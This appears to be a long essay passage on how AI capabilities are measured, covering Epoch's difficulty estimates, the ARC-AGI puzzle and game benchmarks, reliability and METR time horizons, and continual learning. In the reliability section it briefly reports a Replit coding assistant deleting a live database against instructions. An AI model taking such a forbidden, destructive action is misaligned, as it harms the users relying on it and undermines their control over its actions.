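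Suppose a new benchmark appears and GPT-5, with its ECI of 150, scores 2% on it. By Epoch's formula the difficulty is

$$D_b = 150 + \frac{\ln 49}{\alpha_b},$$

which gives about 169 for a slope of 0.21 and about 199 for a slope of 0.08. One low score can't determine the slope. The next 20 points, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, might therefore take models past the halfway mark or leave them under 10%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model has done well on them.

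The estimate also assumes that the new benchmark depends on the same capability as the old ones. If it instead depends on something that models lack altogether, such as learning from months of experience in one job, the formula cannot represent this and would assign the benchmark a very high difficulty because scores are near zero. A forecaster would then expect models to succeed once their general capability rose enough, although raising it might never help. Extrapolating from the factor to such a task therefore assumes the spillover claim.

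Human g has the same limit. It predicts who will do better at mental arithmetic, but psychologists could not have used it to predict whether anyone would ever multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a second. Nobody can, so there are no differences between people for g to explain.

Defenders of the deep explanation can reasonably reply that many tasks in today's factor were once impossible for every model. When FrontierMath's hardest problems first appeared, models solved hardly any of them, but by the time of Epoch's analysis, scores on them already had a positive weight in the first component. If new tasks keep joining the factor as soon as models begin to solve them, the tasks that models still can't solve may join it too.

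But developers knew about FrontierMath and had reason to improve their models' mathematics, so the contingent explanation also predicts that it would join the general factor. Its weight was the lowest of the twelve that Epoch listed, although scores that are nearly all close to zero would lower the weight under either explanation. Tasks that were once impossible for every model and that no company has tried to improve on would be a better test. Someone could collect such tasks now, keep them private and test each new generation of models on them. If most of the scores began to rise at about the same time, that would be much better evidence for a shared ability than another high correlation between public benchmarks.

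## The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of three puzzle benchmarks, is the closest thing to such a private collection of tasks. The leading language models at first scored close to zero on them. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first benchmark in 2019 and kept 200 of its 1,000 puzzles secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he later co-founded, made the other two.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Strong chess play, for example, is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a program. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level at a new task,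 the one that needed less practice and built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

Most benchmarks measure only the level of skill a system reaches. Chollet wanted a test with tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, a small, fixed amount of practice, and an explicit list of the knowledge the test assumes. He also said developers should not be able to generate new practice material at will.

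### The puzzles and the 2019 claim

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by a new input. In one puzzle, the input contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the output the line continues until it touches the obstacle and bounces off. The solver has to infer this rule from the examples and draw the output for the new grid, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The puzzles contain no words and require only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate, such as that objects hold together, how to count to about ten, and what symmetry is.

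He suggested that a program able to solve the puzzles as well as a human would let people "program an AI from demonstrations alone". He also suggested that it could do a wide range of tasks that normally take human-like reasoning, with a scope close to that of human thought. This is a spillover claim, and his evidence was that scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well people do at other mental tasks.

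Chollet's own objection to chess could also be raised against that evidence. It comes from people, and may not hold for a program that reached a human score some other way, such as by training on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and wrote that they might prove as wrong as Allen Newell's hopes for chess, especially if the puzzles turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts.

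### From 20% to o3

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It had a library of hand-written operations on grids and tried combinations of them until some reproduced the examples. Combining the two best entries gave 31%, according to *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), and by mid-2024 the record was only 34%. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

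In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes. The main prize was for an open-source program that solved 85% of the secret puzzles. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills. It expected a solution to open "a completely new programming paradigm" and to lie "on the critical path towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

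Critics replied that solving many other toy benchmarks, including Go, had produced little practical result. A day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) answered that beating the puzzles was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. But it also wrote that a solution would at a minimum fix AI systems' habit of making things up and giving inconsistent answers, which keeps users from trusting them. This claim was narrower than Chollet's in 2019, but much less hedged. Greg Kamradt, who helped run the competition and later became the foundation's president, expected part of a solution to be the "1-2 missing pieces" of AGI (*How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, 2024).

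By September the record had risen to 46%. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) concluded that "existing approaches are insufficient". The competition ended at 53.5%, reached with test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network on each puzzle's examples before answering.

OpenAI's o3 beat all of these in December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. Human solvers charged about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and it released a different version the following April.

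Chollet's explanation was that a plain language model stores many small procedures and retrieves whichever fits the prompt, but can't combine them into a new one. He thought o3 could combine them by searching through many written chains of reasoning for one that worked. He admitted this was speculation, since OpenAI had not disclosed the method.

Although o3's score of 87.5% was above the 85% target, ARC Prize did not regard the model as AGI. It wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI", as it had said many times that year, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, solving one set of puzzles is not enough to show that a system is AGI, because someone may still devise another set that it fails.

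ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a puzzle took people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, and Chollet expected a smart person to score over 95%. The winner of that year's competition reached 24% with a small network trained partly on artificial puzzles. General-purpose models soon scored higher. Alberto reports in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions in July 2026, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

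### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, lists the abilities the foundation expected the games to require besides reasoning: exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal.

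Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that humans solve 100% of the games means this, and does not mean that a typical person finishes every one. The score also depends on speed. If a person needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap. Here $h$ is roughly the median among the people who finished, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level in three times as many moves as people would score only 11%, so a low score doesn't show how many games a model solved.

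The table gives the scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games, together with what OpenAI's models scored when they used OpenAI's own settings.

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### One model, two scores

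The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies and discards its hidden reasoning after each move. OpenAI's harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The title reports a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may not come from the same set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the settings because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and any customer could use them. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games.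 With one such harness, written by researchers at Duke University, ARC Prize had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 go from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stay at 0% on another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results for Astra. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the other cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. With its reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on OpenAI's settings. That run can't have had much hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

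Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more moves than people even once they could finish the games. On OpenAI's settings and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the standard harness, Astra took notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

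The 99.9% score is the fairer one to compare with human players, because people remember what they did a minute ago. Progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra should be measured on the standard harness, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, because only that harness treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared 99.9% with 7.8%. As of early October 2026, no later model was publicly known to have beaten either of Astra's scores.

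### What came with each solution

By December 2024, an ensemble of many competition entries that each used little compute could solve 81% of the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, four points short of the score that ARC Prize counts as a solution. These programs could do nothing but colour in grids. ARC-AGI-1 thus had a nearly complete narrow solution, as chess did, so the claim that the puzzles require general intelligence is false for that version.

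General-purpose models brought progress beyond the puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report credits the first two benchmarks with detecting the arrival of reasoning models and useful programming agents. The same kind of training improved all of these abilities, so the puzzle scores were a sign of the wider progress and need not have caused any of it. The report adds that the new reasoning ability works only where a model already knows the field and a program can check its answers. People can reason about things they know little about, so this is much narrower than the scope Chollet imagined in 2019.

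The claim about trust is easier to check. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both grid benchmarks, but Alberto, who admired the model, still wrote about gaps in its reliability.

A model need not master the puzzles before it masters other things. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On security tests listed by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. All these figures are the company's own. They show that Astra improved at many things at once, but at some of them much less than at ARC Prize's games.

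ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals and no chance events, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Its next benchmark may concern open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

### Missing capability or training target

One reading of ARC Prize's history is that each version of its test exposed something models lacked, which developers then supplied. The best evidence for this reading is ARC-AGI-1. Years of scaling up language models had barely raised scores on it, and ARC Prize reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. When developers added reasoning, scores rose sharply, as did results in programming and mathematics.

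The alternative is that developers targeted each benchmark. ARC Prize itself believes that they trained models towards the first two, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence includes a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 magenta, as they are in ARC-AGI. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until few puzzles are unfamiliar. Chollet's 2019 rule against tasks that people can generate at will was meant to prevent this.

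The two accounts explain different parts of the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores. Practice on the public puzzles can hardly explain all of o3's jump, since competitors had practised on them for years without coming close. But a score of over 90% at negligible cost, achieved after ARC Prize had found signs of training on the puzzles, is weak evidence that a model can handle new ones. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking this by testing whether a model that produces the right grid can also apply the same rule in closely related tasks.

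It is still unclear how to interpret Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize made its private games deliberately different from the public ones, so memory of the public games can't account for the score. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on its own games in the same style. The benchmark's July results also partly reflected the harness, since two general settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score several times over.

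Other critics doubt the definition behind the benchmarks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Results across versions partly support this. Reasoning models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 started below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although Chollet had meant all three to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), likewise found that existing methods generalised poorly from one version to the next.

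The resets are weaker evidence than they look, however, because ARC Prize sets out to find tasks that people find easy and current models fail. If the designers succeed, scores on any new version will start near zero, however much models have learned since the last one. The speed at which scores recover is more informative, and it has increased. Models took about five years to reach 85% on the first benchmark, at most 16 months to pass 90% on the second, and under six months to reach 99.9% on the third with OpenAI's settings. A growing general ability would produce that pattern, but so would developers learning to prepare for ARC Prize's next test.

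## Reliability as the gate to automation

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a model can solve a problem at all. A company that wants to automate a job also needs to know whether the model will get it right every time. On one common view, reliability is now the main obstacle to automation, because models can already do most steps of most office jobs but make mistakes too often to work unsupervised. If so, reliability is a missing capability, and many tasks would become automatable at once when models passed some threshold.

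Researchers have argued for parts of this view. Toby Ord's February 2026 essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, calls a 99% success rate "a threshold that is necessary for much useful work". Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even models which sometimes succeed at hard tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues write that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system" if it completes nine tasks in ten and nobody can predict when it will fail. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. None of these researchers says that reliability is all that is missing, and the forecast of many tasks opening together depends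 on that claim.

### How errors compound

If each step of a job succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the job, then a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. This gives the earlier figure of 37% for 100 steps at 99% each. To finish the 100-step job 95% of the time, a model needs a success rate of $0.95^{1/100}$, or about 99.95%, on each step. That is one error in about 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

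| Success per step | 10-step job | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes little difference to a ten-step job, but a 100-step job goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Jobs of about that length would all improve together, whatever their subject, as long as the model's error rate is the same in all of them.

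The error rate has to fall by a factor of $\ln(0.1)/\ln(0.9) \approx 22$ for the chance of finishing a job to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes about two and a half years if the error rate halves every seven months, and about a year and a half if it halves every four. A job ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower for the same chance of success.

Repairing mistakes raises these figures greatly. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its errors. Only 0.05% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the 100-step job succeeds 95% of the time. A general ability to correct its own mistakes at this rate would therefore help a model with long jobs as much as making one-twentieth as many mistakes.

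### The O-ring model

Economists have a similar model of production. As Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, recounts, Michael Kremer named his 1993 "O-ring theory" after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified form of the model, a product takes $n$ tasks, task $i$ has a quality $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the product is worth

$$Y = B \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n,$$

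where $B$ is its value if every task goes perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already good. In a product with ten tasks, raising the last from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 3.5% of $B$ if the other nine are at 0.9, and 8.2% if they are at 0.99.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to machines. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that are not automated, so automating some tasks lets the worker do the rest better. Firms in the model automate in jumps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also derive non-linear gains from better AI, in a model where AI can carry out several adjacent steps as a chain.

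These results support the expectation of sudden change, at least within one kind of job. But the Gans and Goldfarb paper also concludes that workers can earn more under partial automation because the tasks left to them become more valuable, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's post *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The models also take the quality of the machines as given, so they describe what firms would do if AI systems became good at every task in a job, but not whether AI systems will improve at the last few tasks along with the others.

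### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known data on how success declines with length are the results behind METR's time horizons. METR now runs each model about six times on each of some 230 tasks. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its methods, it then fits a curve for each model,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time $t$. When $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives a horizon of $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

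Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance,

$$p = 2^{-t/h},$$

and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Ord found that this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. It also explains why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

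Under this model the 80% horizon is $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5) \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. METR found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and that each extra nine would take two more years. If horizons double every four months, the delays are about two years and just over one year.

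### Slips and missing skills

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes.

One possible reason is that the failures cluster in certain tasks. If a model never failed on half of the tasks and had a half-life of 37 minutes on the other half, it would succeed on 80% of all tasks at 27 minutes and on 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, which are METR's two figures. It would fail almost all the long tasks in the second half. Lowering its general rate of slips wouldn't help with the first half, where it already never fails, and in the second half it may need a skill it doesn't have.

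But the ratio alone is weak evidence for this. METR's curve is very sensitive to odd failures on easy tasks, which flatten it and so raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its ratio would be about 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. METR also found that a curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. One model's unusually flat curve may therefore be mostly noise.

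By then Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for another reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and the fitted rate fell for every model. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail per minute the further they get into a task. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. In the imaginary example above, each task has a constant failure rate, but the average rate falls with length because by then the model has already failed most of the hard tasks.

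Running a model repeatedly on the same task shows whether it fails there consistently or only sometimes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and varies on the rest. If its success on each of those tasks were a coin toss, six runs would all agree on only 3% of them. Zhao reports that, in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, all runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if runs were independent.

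Zhao also cites a calculation of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all of four runs. This length is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant within each task, even if some tasks were harder than others, and the same length if the model either always or never solved a given task. So the failures cluster more than Ord's original model allows, but some are still due to chance. Zhao can't say whether the failure rate rises during a task or human time is just a loose measure of difficulty. Finding out would require testing the same task at several lengths.

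Clustering limits how much repetition can improve reliability. If a model has an even chance on every task and someone can recognise a good result, three attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 87.5%. With GPT-5's pattern, repetition helps only on the middle third of tasks, so the success rate cannot rise much above two thirds.

Work inside AI companies shows signs of the same clustering. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the task length would have squared the success rate, lowering it to about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than its length, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25%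 for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers probably hold back long tasks that they expect an agent to fail, which would also make the decline smaller.

These rates are far below what benchmarks would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long skilled people new to a project take. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the software's maintainers.

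### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A time horizon combines two facts about a model, whether it can do a task and whether it does so every time. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the second separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can be catastrophic:

- *Consistency* is getting the same result, in the same way and at a similar cost, when the task is the same.
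- *Robustness* is coping with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that fail.
- *Predictability* is having a confidence that matches how often the agent is right.
- *Safety* is breaking few rules, and none with serious consequences.

They defined twelve metrics, most of which don't reward accuracy itself. To measure consistency of outcomes, for example, they average $(2p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. An agent that always fails a task scores the maximum of 1 on it, as does one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

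Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which involve changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

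Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models gave much better estimates of how often they would be right and broke fewer rules. Their outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. On GAIA, newer models were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded requests.

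This is good evidence that reliability doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, but it has limits. The overall score leaves out safety, one of the dimensions that improved most, because Rabanser and colleagues didn't want an average to hide rare disasters. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The consistency formula also guarantees a rise once accuracy gets close to 100%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs at every task scores 0.64 for consistency, and one that succeeds on 99% scores 0.96. Slow progress in reliability while models still fail many tasks therefore doesn't rule out fast progress later.

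### One ability or many

The best argument for treating reliability as one capability is that models seem to have learned a general ability to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. The main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 failures, but only two of the o1 failures, was that the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The tasks were varied, so the improvement was probably not specific to any one of them.

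The trend in horizons also fits this reading. Up to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, as we would expect if a single failure rate were falling on all tasks. Ord described Hamilton's curves similarly, with newer models failing less at every point in a task and the shape of the decline staying much the same. Anyone who expects this to continue can argue that one improvement in reliability helps with every long task.

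However, a model can repair only the mistakes it recognises. A program that crashes produces an error message, and almost any model can learn to respond to that. If a model misunderstands a tax rule, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its own work. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 16 of o1's 32, though o1 was failing harder tasks.

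The uneven results that Rabanser and colleagues found also fit better with the view that unreliability is many separate failures. If a single ability produced consistency, confidence and obedience to rules, all three should have improved together. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for the ones that improved.

Some failures have nothing to do with reliability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR test from November in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. Making fewer slips would not help a model that fails every time. For work of this kind, the premise that models can already do most of the steps is false.

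In software and other work where the task itself reveals mistakes, noticing and repairing errors looks like a fairly general skill that has improved quickly, so it could act as something like a gate to automation. It is much less likely to make it possible to automate work in which nobody can tell until much later whether a step was right.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Even if AI's error rate were the same on every task and fell for all of them at once, tasks would become automatable at different times, because they need very different success rates. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Programmers widely adopted AI assistants that still made many mistakes, since a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

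A simple calculation shows how much checking lowers the bar. Suppose a job takes a person one hour, checking an agent's version takes $c$ hours, and the person does the job from scratch whenever the agent has got it wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the person spends on average

$$c + (1 - p)$$

hours, which is less than one hour whenever $p > c$. If checking takes six minutes, an agent that is right more than 10% of the time already saves time. If checking takes 48 minutes, as it might for a legal memo whose every source someone has to read, the agent has to be right more than 80% of the time.

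Checking partway through a job also helps. With 99% success per step, an agent that does all 100 steps before anyone checks the result needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps of work. If someone checks after every ten steps and has the agent redo only the faulty stretch, the average falls to about 111 steps. This works only if the errors are random, because an agent that lacks the skill for one stretch will fail it on every attempt.

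Both calculations assume that the checker catches every error and that a failed attempt does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues list cases where failed attempts did cause harm, such as when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. A driverless taxi's mistake can injure someone before anyone can check it, which is why Waymo's cars needed a very low crash rate before they could carry passengers without a driver.

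The reliability a job requires before it is worth automating depends on how much effort it takes to check the work and how much damage a mistake does. On Ord's original model, with horizons doubling every four to seven months, a job worth handing over at 50% reliability would be ready to automate two to four years before an equally long job that requires 99%. The gap would be longer if, as Ord now suspects, the true 99% horizons are shorter than that model implies. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks than it has.

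## Continual learning and other short lists of missing capabilities

Reliability is one of several capabilities that people have proposed AI systems still lack. By 2025 the usual claim was that models could already do most of what people do at a desk, and that adding a short list of missing capabilities would let them do nearly all the rest. Lenat made an earlier bet of this kind when he started Cyc. Today's lists most often include *continual learning*, which means lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed.

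### Patel's case and Lambert's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known case in a June 2025 essay on the podcast's site. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools from language models for his show, to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick clips worth posting and help him draft essays. These tasks are short and involve only language, so models ought to be good at them. He rated the models five out of ten, and they did not get better. His human editors had improved by noticing what he and his audience liked, but he had no way to train a model like that.

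He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having touched the instrument. No notes would be enough, because a student has to learn by blowing, listening and adjusting.

Patel granted that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Carrying a summary forward helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo an improvement that he and it had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

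He estimated that fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped. He gave even odds to AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. After that he expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", since copies of one model could learn different jobs and pool what they learned. This is a production claim, because someone still has to place the model in each job, much as Shapiro would have sent his learning system to school.

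Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, published a reply that August, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thought Patel was wrong to measure models by how closely they resemble people, and compared AI to flight, where engineers long ago stopped trying to build a bird and now work on improving the aeroplane. He wrote that language model systems will learn continually, but not the way humans do. Models already pick up context very quickly, and he expected further scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He predicted that this would start to look magical within 18 months, or by early 2027.

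Patel and Lambert disagree mainly about how much of what a worker learns will fit into text, and Lambert expects more of it to fit. The saxophone is a strong example for Patel's view, because much of the skill is in the lips and fingers and nobody can write it down. Software supports Lambert's view, and Patel concedes that it is "very text-based". An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy falls in between.

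Patel has since broadened his case and made his forecast more gradual. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher told her that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answered that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, so training a model for each would never be worthwhile. He took the large sums that AI companies spend on teaching models particular skills, such as using Excel, as a sign that the companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that practising enough different skills might teach a model how to learn. If so, models with more such training should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster.

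By then Patel no longer expected a sudden jump. He thought that companies would release an early version of continual learning in 2026, that rivals would soon copy it, and that human-level learning was another five to ten years away. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone argument but now expected the leading company's advantage to grow, because the best model would attract the most work to learn from. Lambert worries about the same feedback loop for another reason. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as writing that he would rather companies with misaligned incentives did not offer continual learning to the public at all.

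### How a deployed model can learn

Developers could build what a system learns into the model's weights, or store it elsewhere and leave the weights unchanged.

Changing the weights causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new destroys old abilities. Imagine a network with a single weight $w$. Its error is $(w-1)^2$ on an old task and $(w+1)^2$ on a new one. After training on the old task, $w = 1$. Training on the new task alone moves $w$ to $-1$, and the old task's error rises from 0 to 4. One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the old value, so that training minimises

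$$(w+1)^2 + \lambda (w-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = (\lambda - 1)/(\lambda + 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the network ends at $w = 0$ and has an error of 1 on both tasks. With $\lambda = 9$ it keeps the old task almost intact and hardly learns the new one. Real networks have billions of weights, so some setting usually suits both tasks, but training on the new data alone tends not to find it.

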